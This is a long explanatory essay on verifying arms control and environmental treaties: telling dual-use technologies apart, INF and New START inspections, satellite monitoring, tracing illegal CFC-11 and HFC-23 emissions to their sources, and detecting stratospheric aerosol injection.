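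When a technology's military and civilian forms look alike, a state needs closer access to detect cheating. That access is more dangerous to grant if the technology is widely used, because inspectors may learn military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. This argument builds on earlier work by Coe and Vaynman on the conflict between transparency and security.

A missile silo and a fermenter, a tank in which microbes grow, come out very differently on these tests:

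| | Missile silo | Fermenter |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A deep shaft with a heavy door, unlike any common civilian structure | The same kind of tank whether it makes vaccines or weapons |
| Location | Usually a remote, guarded field | An ordinary laboratory or factory |
| Time to convert from civilian use | Long, because the silo has to be dug | Potentially short |
| Range of uses | Very narrow | Medicine, food, farming and chemicals |

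An outside observer can identify a missile silo without entering it, and an inspector who does enter learns little about the rest of the country's army or industry. The observer can tell almost nothing from a fermenter, which may serve civilian or military purposes. Inspectors could look more closely, but they would have to visit many civilian plants, whose owners would fear for their trade secrets. This ambiguity can also cause false alarms, as it did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

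How easily a state can tell another's weapons from its civilian technology can change over time. In 1964, the superpowers discussed freezing their ballistic missile forces. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites at the time, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet military had moved its missiles into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, which made the SALT agreements easier to reach.

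Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change in the rockets mattered independently of better satellites, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described physical differences between the two kinds of rocket. But satellites were improving at the same time, and a single estimate can't show how much each development contributed. The superpowers also had stronger reasons to negotiate after the Cuban missile crisis and once their forces were closer to equal.

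Space weapons became harder to identify from outside as spacecraft gained more uses. Early satellites had few uses, and American officials were confident that they could recognise an orbiting bomb, so the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspectors. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. During the first round, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. The Reagan administration later objected to inspections of its spacecraft because they could reveal too much.

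Some technologies pass only one of the tests. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but nuclear technology has few other uses, so governments have been willing to admit inspectors. An American official said in 1967 that his government could often find a nuclear facility by its own means but usually could not tell what went on inside. Warships are the opposite case. Navies and merchants use ships for many purposes, but a battleship looks nothing like a freighter, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each country's own intelligence.

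Even when a weapon is easy to recognise, it can be hard to measure. Japan declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers of the 1930s at 8,500 tons each. They were considerably heavier, but a foreign naval attaché who recognised them as cruisers could not weigh them.

Vaynman and Volpe checked their explanation against 24 military technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases. They judged that 23 of these strongly supported it. Of the five cases in which a technology failed both tests, only biological weapons produced an agreement, and it lacked verification. However, Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves, and only two cases fell into the most favourable group. Some of the least favourable cases, such as cyber weapons and modern drones, are fairly recent, so states have had less time to negotiate over them.

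They expect AI to fail both tests, because military systems will resemble civilian ones and the technology will spread throughout the economy. That would be a serious problem for a ban on military AI. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to both civilian and military projects, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart, but they would still have to find and measure the runs.

### Two missiles that looked alike

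The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one, so the United States had to tell them apart. Both travelled on large trucks, inside sealed canisters. Analysts could distinguish the trucks in a good photograph, since the SS-20's had six axles and the SS-25's had seven, but they could not see which missile was in a canister.

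The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar canisters and first stages that looked similar from outside, and the same factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, assembled both. The Soviet Union could therefore have continued building SS-20s while claiming to build SS-25s. Satellite images could show trains leaving the factory but not what they carried.

The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live at Votkinsk and monitor its gates. They measured the large vehicles that left, and later X-rayed missile canisters. At former SS-20 bases that had switched to the SS-25, inspectors held neutron detectors against the canisters, because the SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern of radiation from the SS-25's one. For other SS-25 bases, the treaty relied on satellite photographs, and up to six times a year the Americans could ask the Soviets to open the garage roofs at a base and bring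 the missiles into the open.

Vaynman and Volpe's first test covers only whether military and civilian forms can be distinguished, so it misses the difficulty in this case. The SS-20 was easy to distinguish from any civilian vehicle, but that helped little because the missile it resembled was a legal weapon. Their second test better explains the limits on inspection. Officials on both sides feared that inspectors would learn about other weapons and factories, so the treaty ended inspections after 13 years and left later monitoring to national intelligence.

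Later agreements combined these methods. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes national technical means as the source of most of the information the two countries need. But since the 1980s, their treaties have also required them to exchange data, notify each other of changes and admit inspectors to check that data.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Inspectors could visit up to 18 times a year. The visits stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation and halted the data exchanges, though it promised to respect the limits. The United States then withheld its own data.

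The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump did not accept and wanted a new agreement that included China, which has refused to join. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026".

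The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that American and Russian negotiators agreed that talks should start quickly, but its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, ruled out an informal extension of the limits (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In late September, Peskov was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

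The United States and Russia can still photograph each other's missile fields, but their promise not to interfere with national technical means was part of New START. Before the treaty expired, the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* warned that this formal protection would lapse with it. A 1988 agreement still commits the two countries to announce launches of long-range missiles.

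### Satellites instead of inspectors

Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that would need no inspectors, using what they call *cooperative technical means*. The SALT rules barred states from obstructing each other's satellites. Under the proposal, states would display their weapons to those satellites, as the Soviets did when they opened their garage roofs.

The two governments would first reaffirm New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and renew the promise not to interfere with satellites. Each could then choose one of the other's silos and a time for its door to be open. The host could make the contents easier to identify by lighting the shaft, painting the missile's cover a distinctive colour, or putting a radar reflector in an empty silo. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry codes that satellites could read.

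To let another state count its warheads, the host would remove a missile's nose cover so that a passing satellite could see the re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads. It would be simpler to assign each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, much as New START counted every bomber as carrying one.

Warheads in storage would require a different method, which uses radar satellites. These satellites send out their own microwave pulses, so they can work at night and through cloud. Analysts can detect small disturbances of the ground by comparing data from two passes. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads around storage sites with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that an undeclared truck would leave a trace.

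The results of several of these checks would be easy to misread. In one commercial picture of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the bumps in the tubes were missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites have sharper cameras. A picture that Trump posted in 2019 revealed that American ones could show details of 10 centimetres or less. But a sharper picture would not necessarily expose an inflatable decoy, and no satellite picture can show whether a re-entry vehicle contains a nuclear warhead. New START's inspectors could use radiation detectors to check objects that the host had declared non-nuclear.

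Predictable satellite orbits create another weakness. Loading a large Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so if usable satellite passes are more than 12 hours apart, a crew can start after one and finish before the next. The monitoring state therefore needs more frequent coverage, including radar for cloudy days.

Remote checks would disrupt a base less than a visit would, so an agreement could allow more of them. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has secretly added warheads to 40. Ten random checks would have about a 66% chance of including at least one of those 40, and thirty would have about a 96% chance. If the country had altered only four missiles, the chances would fall to 10% and 27%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every check on an altered missile exposes the extra warheads, but they support Morić and Korda's view that large violations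 would be much harder to hide than small ones.

Morić and Korda cite an American assessment from January 2025, nearly five years after the last inspections, as evidence that remote monitoring can work. It found "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above New START's limits. This does not rule out smaller breaches, such as a few extra warheads on existing missiles. The analysts could also compare their images with years of earlier declarations and inspections, a baseline that will become less useful as both arsenals change.

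Morić and Korda argue that their plan would be easier to negotiate than one with inspections, which Russia opposes. But Putin offered to keep the old limits for a year without requiring new inspections, and Washington still did not accept. Removing inspections from a future agreement would not settle the dispute over whether China should be part of it.

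## Can banned or under-reported emissions be traced to a country?

Unlike a missile silo, which stays where a satellite can photograph it, a gas drifts out of the country that released it. Anyone downwind can collect a sample, but by then the gas has mixed with the same gas from other countries. Treaties limit each country's emissions, but an instrument on an island can measure only what is in the passing air. Scientists use source inversion to work back from the measurement to the emitter. American analysts applied this method to Soviet bomb debris in 1949, and Sandia is now applying it to aerosols in the stratosphere. Its best-known success involved CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer.

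### From readings to emissions

In *Continental-scale contributions to the global CFC-11 emission increase between 2012 and 2017*, Hu, Montzka and colleagues (2022) subtract the background from the concentration of CFC-11 in an air sample. The background is the concentration the air would have had without recent emissions upwind, and the remainder is called the *enhancement*. The largest enhancements over the Pacific were about 3 parts per trillion (ppt), on top of a background of roughly 230 ppt.

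A wind model then links each sample to possible sources. Hu and colleagues simulated 5,000 particles at the place and time of each sample and traced them backwards through the recorded winds for 30 days. Emissions from places where many particles passed near the ground would have affected the sample most. The resulting map, a *footprint*, shows how much the reading would rise for each unit of gas emitted in each place.

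Many different patterns of emissions could produce the same readings, so the scientists also need a *prior*, a first estimate based on something other than the readings, such as industry records or population. A computer then looks for the emissions that best fit both the readings and the prior. In simplified form, it minimises

L = ½ Σ (*z* − *Hs*)² / *r*² + ½ Σ (*s* − *s*<sub>p</sub>)² / *q*²

where *z* is the measured enhancement, *H* the footprint, *s* the emissions being sought and *s*<sub>p</sub> the prior. The first sum grows as the emissions fit the readings less well, and the second as they move away from the prior. The expected errors, *r* for the readings and *q* for the prior, determine how much each sum counts.

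In a made-up example, two regions, East and West, emit a gas that is measured at two stations. Each thousand tonnes a year from East raises the reading by 0.5 ppt at the first station and 0.1 ppt at the second. Each thousand tonnes a year from West raises the readings by 0.1 and 0.4 ppt. According to official records, East emits 4 thousand tonnes a year and West emits 5, which should raise the readings by 2.5 and 2.4 ppt. The measured increases are 5.5 and 3.0 ppt.

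If the readings are uncertain by 0.5 ppt and the records by 5 thousand tonnes, the formula gives these scores:

| Emissions from East and West (thousand tonnes a year) | Misfit with readings | Departure from prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (the records) | 18.72 | 0 | 18.72 |
| 10 and 5 (an exact match to the readings) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 9.7 and 5.1 (the best fit) | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

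East therefore appears to emit more than twice the amount in its records. The estimate for East is uncertain by about 1.1 thousand tonnes, much less than the gap.

Suppose the second station closes. The first reading of 5.5 ppt still fits emissions of 10 and 5, but it also fits 9 and 10, or 8 and 15. If the wind never carries West's air to the first station, West could emit 5 thousand tonnes or 50 without changing the reading. The computer would still produce a figure for West, but that figure would just be the 5 thousand tonnes from the official records.

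Hu and colleagues found this problem in real data. They ran their inversion 23 times, in many cases with priors they knew were unrealistic, such as one that added 20,000 tonnes a year to a single region's emissions. Their estimates for Asia, Europe and North America stayed consistent, but those for South America, Africa and Australia depended strongly on the prior because the samples contained little information about emissions there.

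### The return of a banned gas

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 in refrigeration and to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to end production by 2010 and reported that they had. Old foam and equipment still held a large stock, or *bank*, of the gas, which would leak out for decades. Scientists expected the leak to shrink and the concentration in the air to fall faster each year.

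The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady 2.1 ppt a year from 2002 to 2012. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decline had slowed to about 1.0 ppt a year by 2015–2017.

Scientists can detect rising CFC-11 emissions even while the gas's concentration is falling, because the atmosphere destroys it at a roughly known rate. At 230 ppt, the air holds about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11. If a molecule survives for 57.5 years on average, the atmosphere destroys about 95 thousand tonnes a year. But the total was falling by only about 25 thousand tonnes a year, so emissions must have been about 70 thousand tonnes a year. With a fuller model, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 67 thousand tonnes a year in 2014–2016, which was 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes a year above the 2002–2012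 average.

The weak point is the estimate of how fast the gas is destroyed in the stratosphere, which varies with the circulation there. If the atmosphere had destroyed 6,000 tonnes a year less than the model assumed, nearly half of the apparent increase would disappear. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional atmospheric simulations and concluded that they might have overestimated the increase by as much as 50%.

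Two other observations convinced them that much of the rise in emissions was real. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which happened in their simulations only when emissions rose. And at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 rose and fell with them only after 2012.

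The increase in emissions could have come from the bank rather than from new production. But old foam would have had to start leaking twice as fast as before, which seemed improbable. Demolition of old buildings should also have raised emissions first in the developed countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions had been falling. Factories can make some CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but Montzka and colleagues expected the amount to be small. They concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

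### Finding the factories

The global measurements pointed to eastern Asia but could not identify a country. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from stations much closer to the suspected source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that stations outside Asia showed signs of falling emissions in their own regions.

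Inversion traced most of the increase to in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, or about 40 to 60% of the global rise according to Science News. A later estimate by Hu and colleagues suggests that this range is too narrow. They put eastern China's share at 60%, plus or minus 40 percentage points. The margin is wide because both the regional and the global increases are uncertain.

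The stations also could not show who was using the gas or for what. In July 2018, two months after Montzka and colleagues published their findings, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported evidence from ground investigations that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. Its report, *Blowing It* (2018), draws on detailed discussions with company executives, who described the practice as common in the industry. Laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples that some of the companies had supplied.

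EIA calculated that use on the scale the companies described could explain most of the emissions in the global study. This estimate is weaker evidence than the laboratory tests because it relies on what a few firms told investigators about a whole industry. But a *New York Times* investigation also pointed to small factories in eastern China. The atmospheric scientists and the investigators had separately traced the same gas to the same region.

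Chinese authorities themselves then found illegal production and use. They closed some of the plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. EIA reported that the plastics industry's trade association called on companies to boycott illegal foaming agents.

Later measurements show how emissions changed. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, gives these estimates, in thousand tonnes a year:

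| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Elevated years (from 2014 to 2017 or 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

By 2019, emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise. Montzka and others had warned that the illegal emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade if they continued. A later UN-sponsored assessment put the likely delay at one year, according to The Boston Globe's *Restoration of the ozone layer is back on track, scientists say* (2023).

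Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the studies and investigations with causing China's crackdown. The order of events mostly fits, but production may have started to fall before the public alarm of May 2018. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce another banned gas, CFC-12, alongside it. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were higher than expected after 2013, which is further evidence of new production. They dropped one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, suggesting that production declined during 2017 and 2018. However, Montzka had been discussing the slowdown in CFC-11's atmospheric decline at scientific conferences since 2016.

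The system was also slow, taking about five years to produce a firm published finding after the change began around 2013. By then a good deal of the gas was sealed inside new foam, which will leak it over decades. NOAA estimates that eastern China's bank, or stored stock of the gas, grew by 46,000 to 112,000 tonnes. The five-year delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades.

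### Why the evidence was hard to dismiss

The CFC-11 finding was hard to dispute. The gas has no large natural source, so nobody could blame the rise on forests or volcanoes. NOAA's network and a separate international one, AGAGE, both recorded the later fall as well. For the 2021 update, researchers ran four different inversion systems on the Asian data, so the result did not depend on one wind model. They also published the data, which Chinese scientists could check. By contrast, nobody had a second satellite record to compare with the Vela flash of 1979.

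It probably also helped that the apparent culprits were small factories breaking a ban that China had accepted. The Chinese government could close them without admitting to a violation of its own. A government running a secret plant would have had less reason to cooperate, however good the measurements were.

No country did this work alone. The United States had detected the global rise with its own network, but the stations that traced it to eastern China were in South Korea and Japan. The monitoring did not require China's permission, but it depended on neighbouring countries being willing to host the stations.

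### The part nobody located

On the central estimates, eastern China accounted for 7 of the 13 thousand tonnes in the global increase. According to NOAA, the rest could not be located because the observation network has gaps. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma mainly detect emissions from eastern China, where about 35% of the country's population lives. Both stations could have missed new emissions farther west in China or in much of southern or western Asia.

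Hu and colleagues looked for the missing part in samples from two series of research flights, one in 2009–2011 and the other in 2016–2018, along with NOAA's regular measurements. They attributed 86% of the global increase to Asia, with a range of 59 to 115%. (The upper figure exceeds 100% because emissions elsewhere might have fallen.)

Their breakdown within Asia differs considerably from the earlier result. Their best estimates are that temperate eastern Asia, which contains eastern China, accounted for only 15% of the global rise, while temperate western Asia and tropical Asia accounted for about 35% each. But the flights were mostly over remote oceans, where air from different parts of Asia has had time to mix, and none of the three increases was statistically significant once Hu and colleagues included all the uncertainty. The stations in Korea and Japan give better evidence about eastern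 China. The flights give good reason to think other parts of Asia contributed, but not enough to accuse any particular country.

### When the reported cuts do not appear

No new CFC-11 should have been produced, so the breach was fairly clear once scientists had ruled out the bank. HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, is a harder case. It is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and chemical ingredient. China and India make most of the world's HCFC-22, and from 2015 they introduced programmes to capture and destroy the HFC-23.

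A team led by Kieran Stanley calculated in 2020 that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions instead rose to about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest recorded up to then. Using measurements from the Gosan station, Hyeri Park and colleagues found in 2023 that eastern China's emissions had almost doubled between 2008 and 2019, to about 9,500 tonnes a year. They thought it more likely that known factories were failing to destroy the gas as reported than that secret plants were emitting it.

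The measurements were strong evidence that the reported cuts had not fully happened, but they did not establish a treaty violation. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires countries to destroy HFC-23 only "to the extent practicable", and China did not accept the amendment until 2021. An inversion can show how much HFC-23 a region emitted, but it would take inspectors or factory records to show whether destroying more was practicable.

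Some emissions that damage the ozone layer are legal. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients, or *feedstocks*, for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study from April 2026 that put the figure at about 3.6%. Feedstock use also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, much longer than the estimated delay from the illegal CFC-11. A monitoring station cannot tell whether a molecule came from a permitted process or a banned one.

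### Carbon dioxide and methane from orbit

Carbon dioxide is harder to trace to a country than CFC-11, mainly because it has large natural sources. Each year, plants on land absorb more than ten times as much carbon dioxide as people emit by burning fossil fuels, and plants and soils release nearly all of it again. A national estimate based on atmospheric measurements therefore combines a country's fossil fuel emissions with the carbon dioxide its plants and soils absorb and release.

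Suppose a country emits 1,000 million tonnes a year from fossil fuels and its forests absorb a net 200 million. An inversion would show 800 million tonnes entering the air. If the country then cut fossil emissions by 5%, as promised, the total would fall to 750 million. A good year for tree growth could produce the same fall without any cut. Errors in the wind model could hide a real cut, since a margin of 100 million tonnes either way would be twice the size of the promised reduction. Scientists can separate fossil carbon dioxide by measuring carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that has long since decayed in coal and oil, but they have too few measurements to do this everywhere.

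Satellites do better with a single large source. NASA's OCO-2 and OCO-3 instruments have measured carbon dioxide plumes from individual power stations, including Bełchatów in Poland, one of the largest coal plants in Europe. Even a plant that size usually adds only a few parts per million to a background of more than 420, and the instruments can measure the plume only when the sky is clear and they pass close enough. Japan launched another greenhouse-gas satellite, GOSAT-GW, in June 2025, and Europe is building a group of satellites called CO2M to map emissions over wider areas.

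Methane plumes are easier to pick out because the background is much lower, at about 2 parts per million. Europe's TROPOMI instrument covers most of the world every day, but its pixels are several kilometres wide and it usually detects only plumes of roughly ten tonnes an hour or more. Commercial satellites such as GHGSat's can find leaks of around 100 kilograms an hour in good conditions and trace them to a single site, but they have to be pointed at the right place.

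In a 2024 study, Evan Sherwin and colleagues tested nine satellites by releasing known amounts of methane as each one passed overhead, without telling the analysts how much. The analysts never reported methane when there was none, but they missed 41 releases, and only 55% of their average estimates came within 50% of the true rate. Estimates this imprecise can show that a gas field is leaking badly, but they would be poor evidence of whether its operator had exceeded a limit by a fifth.

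To calculate a national total, analysts must also account for thousands of leaks too small for these satellites to detect individually, and for methane from wetlands. MethaneSAT was designed to measure emissions across whole oil and gas regions and might have helped with the small leaks, but its operators lost contact with it in June 2025, after about 15 months in orbit.

Finding the source of a leak has not usually been enough to get it repaired. The UN Environment Programme sends governments and companies alerts when satellites detect large methane plumes from their sites. In late 2025 it reported that they had responded to about 12% of the alerts, up from 1% a year earlier.

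## Could a government tell that another was dimming the sun?

*Stratospheric aerosol injection* is a proposal to cool the Earth by putting a thin haze into the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 17 kilometres up. Aircraft or balloons would release sulphur dioxide, which turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid over weeks or months. These *aerosols*, particles or droplets small enough to float in air, reflect some sunlight back to space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, put 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by 0.5 to 0.8 degrees Celsius for about 18 months. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so anyone who wanted lasting cooling would have to keep releasing sulphur dioxide.

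One country could dim the sun for the whole planet, and the side effects might include changed rainfall and a slower recovery of the ozone layer. Other governments would want to know early. Their task is harder than tracing CFC-11, because volcanoes put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere all the time and no treaty limits how much a state may add.

### The American warning system

The United States has started to build a detection system, which Congress first funded in 2020. According to NOAA's *The U.S. is building an early warning system to detect geoengineering* (2024), which reproduces a *New York Times* report, the system has three parts run by different agencies. NOAA flies balloons to detect changes in the haze, NASA has aircraft that can sample it, and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, has a method for calculating where it came from.

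Each balloon carries a box that weighs less than 2.7 kilograms and costs about $15,000. The box draws air through a laser beam. Every particle scatters some of the light, and the brightness of the flash gives the particle's size. At about 90,000 feet (27 kilometres) a valve lets the helium out slowly, so the balloon drifts down instead of bursting. The trip takes three and a half hours, and the box radios its readings to the ground throughout.

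NOAA's staff recover most of the boxes and reuse them. The programme could hardly afford to replace them all. NOAA's *B2SAP Locations* gives a plan for 48 to 64 flights a year, and losing every box would cost $720,000 to $960,000. The programme's whole budget in 2024 was under $1 million.

The balloons' immediate purpose is to establish a baseline. Troy Thornberry, who runs the programme, wanted regular launches from seven sites for three to five years, after which he thought NOAA could confidently identify an unusual increase.

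If a balloon recorded something suspicious, Thornberry's team would load another instrument onto a truck and drive it to Houston, where NASA keeps three WB-57 aircraft that can fly above 60,000 feet. The instrument measures sulphur dioxide down to one part per trillion. Thornberry estimated that it could be in the air within three weeks and that the flights would cost $1 million to $1.5 million. Investigating a single alarm could therefore cost more than launching balloons for a year. The plan closely follows the one AFTAC uses for suspected nuclear tests.

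The balloon network has grown since 2024. Ten sites had flown the instrument by August 2026, eight of them regularly, according to *Global and systematic stratospheric aerosol number and size distributions* (Smith, Baron and colleagues, 2026). Staff shortages forced NOAA to launch fewer ordinary weather balloons in March 2025 (Pillion, 2025, *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*), but the aerosol flights continued. Two tropical sites, in Suriname and Palau, joined in 2025. The tropics matter because air rises into the stratosphere there and most plans for global cooling would start there or in the subtropics. But those two sites will not have three to five years of data until 2028 to 2030.

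In 2024, Thornberry knew of no other country with a similar programme, though he added, "Maybe because they just don't talk about it." No other government appears to have announced one since. Other countries can use the American readings, which NOAA publishes, and several help collect them. A French university launches the balloons on Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, and New Zealand and Suriname run their own launches.

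### When is a reading unusual?

The stratosphere always contains some particles, because volcanic eruptions, desert dust and smoke from very large wildfires all reach it. The smoke is becoming more common. Smith and colleagues quote an earlier description of the background as "persistently variable" and note that scientists struggle to find a quiet period to measure. Researchers disagree about trends even where records are long. Balloons have counted particles above Laramie, Wyoming, since 1971, yet one study found no trend in the background between 1970 and 2004, while another found a rise after 2002. That study attributed the rise to Asian pollution, and others attributed it to moderate volcanic eruptions.

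NOAA's new sites will have far less data. Boulder, in Colorado, has a flight every two or three weeks, but most of the others aim for one a quarter. Quarterly flights produce 12 profiles in three years, or three for each season, and 20 in five years. That is enough to recognise a very large change, but not to tell whether a moderately high reading is a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-hundred event, which affects the number of false alarms.

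Analysts have other ways to rule out many innocent causes. Satellites, seismometers and infrasound stations record large eruptions, so a plume that matches a known eruption needs no further explanation. The plume's height may also help, since a small amount of sulphur dioxide at great altitude would be unusual for a volcano. Smoke differs chemically from sulphuric acid, and a WB-57 can carry instruments to tell them apart. It carried 17 on research flights in 2023, according to NOAA's *Observations & Measurements*, and NOAA has prepared pallets that let technicians fit instruments quickly after an eruption. Modest eruptions at remote volcanoes are the most likely source of confusion, since their droplets are chemically the same as those from an aircraft's load.

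The system had one good test when the Hunga volcano in Tonga erupted in January 2022. Scientists launched balloons into the plume seven and ten days later, and NOAA and its French partners measured aerosols and sulphur dioxide from a mountain observatory on Réunion over five days. The response was fast, but the team knew about the eruption, and forecasters could tell them when the plume would pass overhead. They would have no such warning of a secret release and would depend on a routine flight to detect it.

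The particle counter also cannot count anything smaller than 140 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. *An unrecognized mode of small particles in the lower stratosphere* (Lyu, Ahern and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent population of particles, typically 30 to 110 nanometres across, that satellites and most balloon instruments barely detect. So the baseline leaves out part of the natural haze. The counter may also miss some droplets newly formed from sulphur dioxide until they grow.

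A state or company might use solid particles instead of sulphur. Researchers have proposed calcite, for example, which might do less harm to the ozone layer. The balloons would still count these particles, but an aircraft searching for sulphur dioxide would find nothing unusual.

### Working back to the source

Winds in the stratosphere blow mostly along lines of latitude and mix the air quickly in that direction. Pinatubo's cloud circled the globe in about three weeks. One launch site can therefore represent its whole latitude, and NOAA can cover the globe with about eight, which makes detection cheaper. But the same mixing hides who released the material. Once a plume has spread around the globe, a reading shows roughly the latitude of the release, but not which country at that latitude was responsible.

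Delay makes this worse. If a site launches a balloon once a quarter, the next launch will come, on average, six and a half weeks after a plume arrives overhead. Adding the three weeks Thornberry gives for the aircraft puts the sample more than nine weeks after the plume's arrival. If half of the remaining sulphur dioxide turns into droplets every 25 days, only about 16% of the gas would be left by then.

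The gas instrument is probably sensitive enough. If 20 tonnes of sulphur dioxide spread evenly through air 1,000 kilometres long, 1,000 kilometres wide and one kilometre deep at an altitude of 20 kilometres, the concentration would be about 100 parts per trillion, a hundred times what the instrument can detect. If the same gas stretched all the way around the equator, the concentration would be 2.5 parts per trillion, which natural variation could easily hide. The crew therefore has to know where to fly while the plume is still compact. If the release continues for months, aircraft have a much better chance of following the plume upwind, because there is always a fresh plume near the source.

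Sandia's method, a form of source inversion, estimates how much material someone released, and perhaps where and when. Laura Swiler, who developed it with Diana Bull and Kara Peterson, called the problem hard because the plume keeps moving. The team used data from the Pinatubo eruption to build the algorithm and then test its accuracy. NOAA's account of the work gives no error figure, so an outsider cannot tell whether the method would place a release within 100 kilometres of its true location or only on the right continent.

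Pinatubo was also an easy case because it was a single enormous burst from a known place on a known date. A 20-tonne aircraft load is about a million times smaller, and a fleet would release material along many paths over many months. A method built and tested on one event may do worse on another. A harder test would give analysts readings from several plumes without telling them the sources.

### Why satellites miss small releases

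Satellites cover the whole world and need nobody's permission, but none now in orbit could quickly detect and characterise the experiments possible with present technology, according to *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, a preprint of April 2026 by Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues. Such experiments would release between a few kilograms and some tens of tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Satellites do measure the haze from volcanic eruptions, but even a moderate eruption puts a million tonnes or more into the stratosphere.

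Each kind of instrument falls short for a different reason:

- SAGE III, on the International Space Station, watches the sun rise and set through the edge of the atmosphere and measures how much light the haze removes. It is precise, but it takes few readings a day and cannot tell sulphuric acid from smoke.
- OMPS-LP looks at sunlight scattered from the edge of the atmosphere. It covers more of the world, with a weaker signal.
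- Space lasers can find thin layers, but only along a narrow track beneath the satellite, and they cannot tell what the layers consist of.
- Infrared instruments that look straight down can recognise sulphuric acid, but they give little idea of its height, so they struggle to pick out a thin layer in the stratosphere.

Sensors like SAGE III can detect a programme only if it releases at least about 1 to 2 million tonnes of sulphur a year. That equals 2 to 4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, since sulphur makes up half the gas's weight. A country could release a million tonnes of the gas a year, several times what a modest eruption contributes in a quiet year, and these sensors might not distinguish it from the background.

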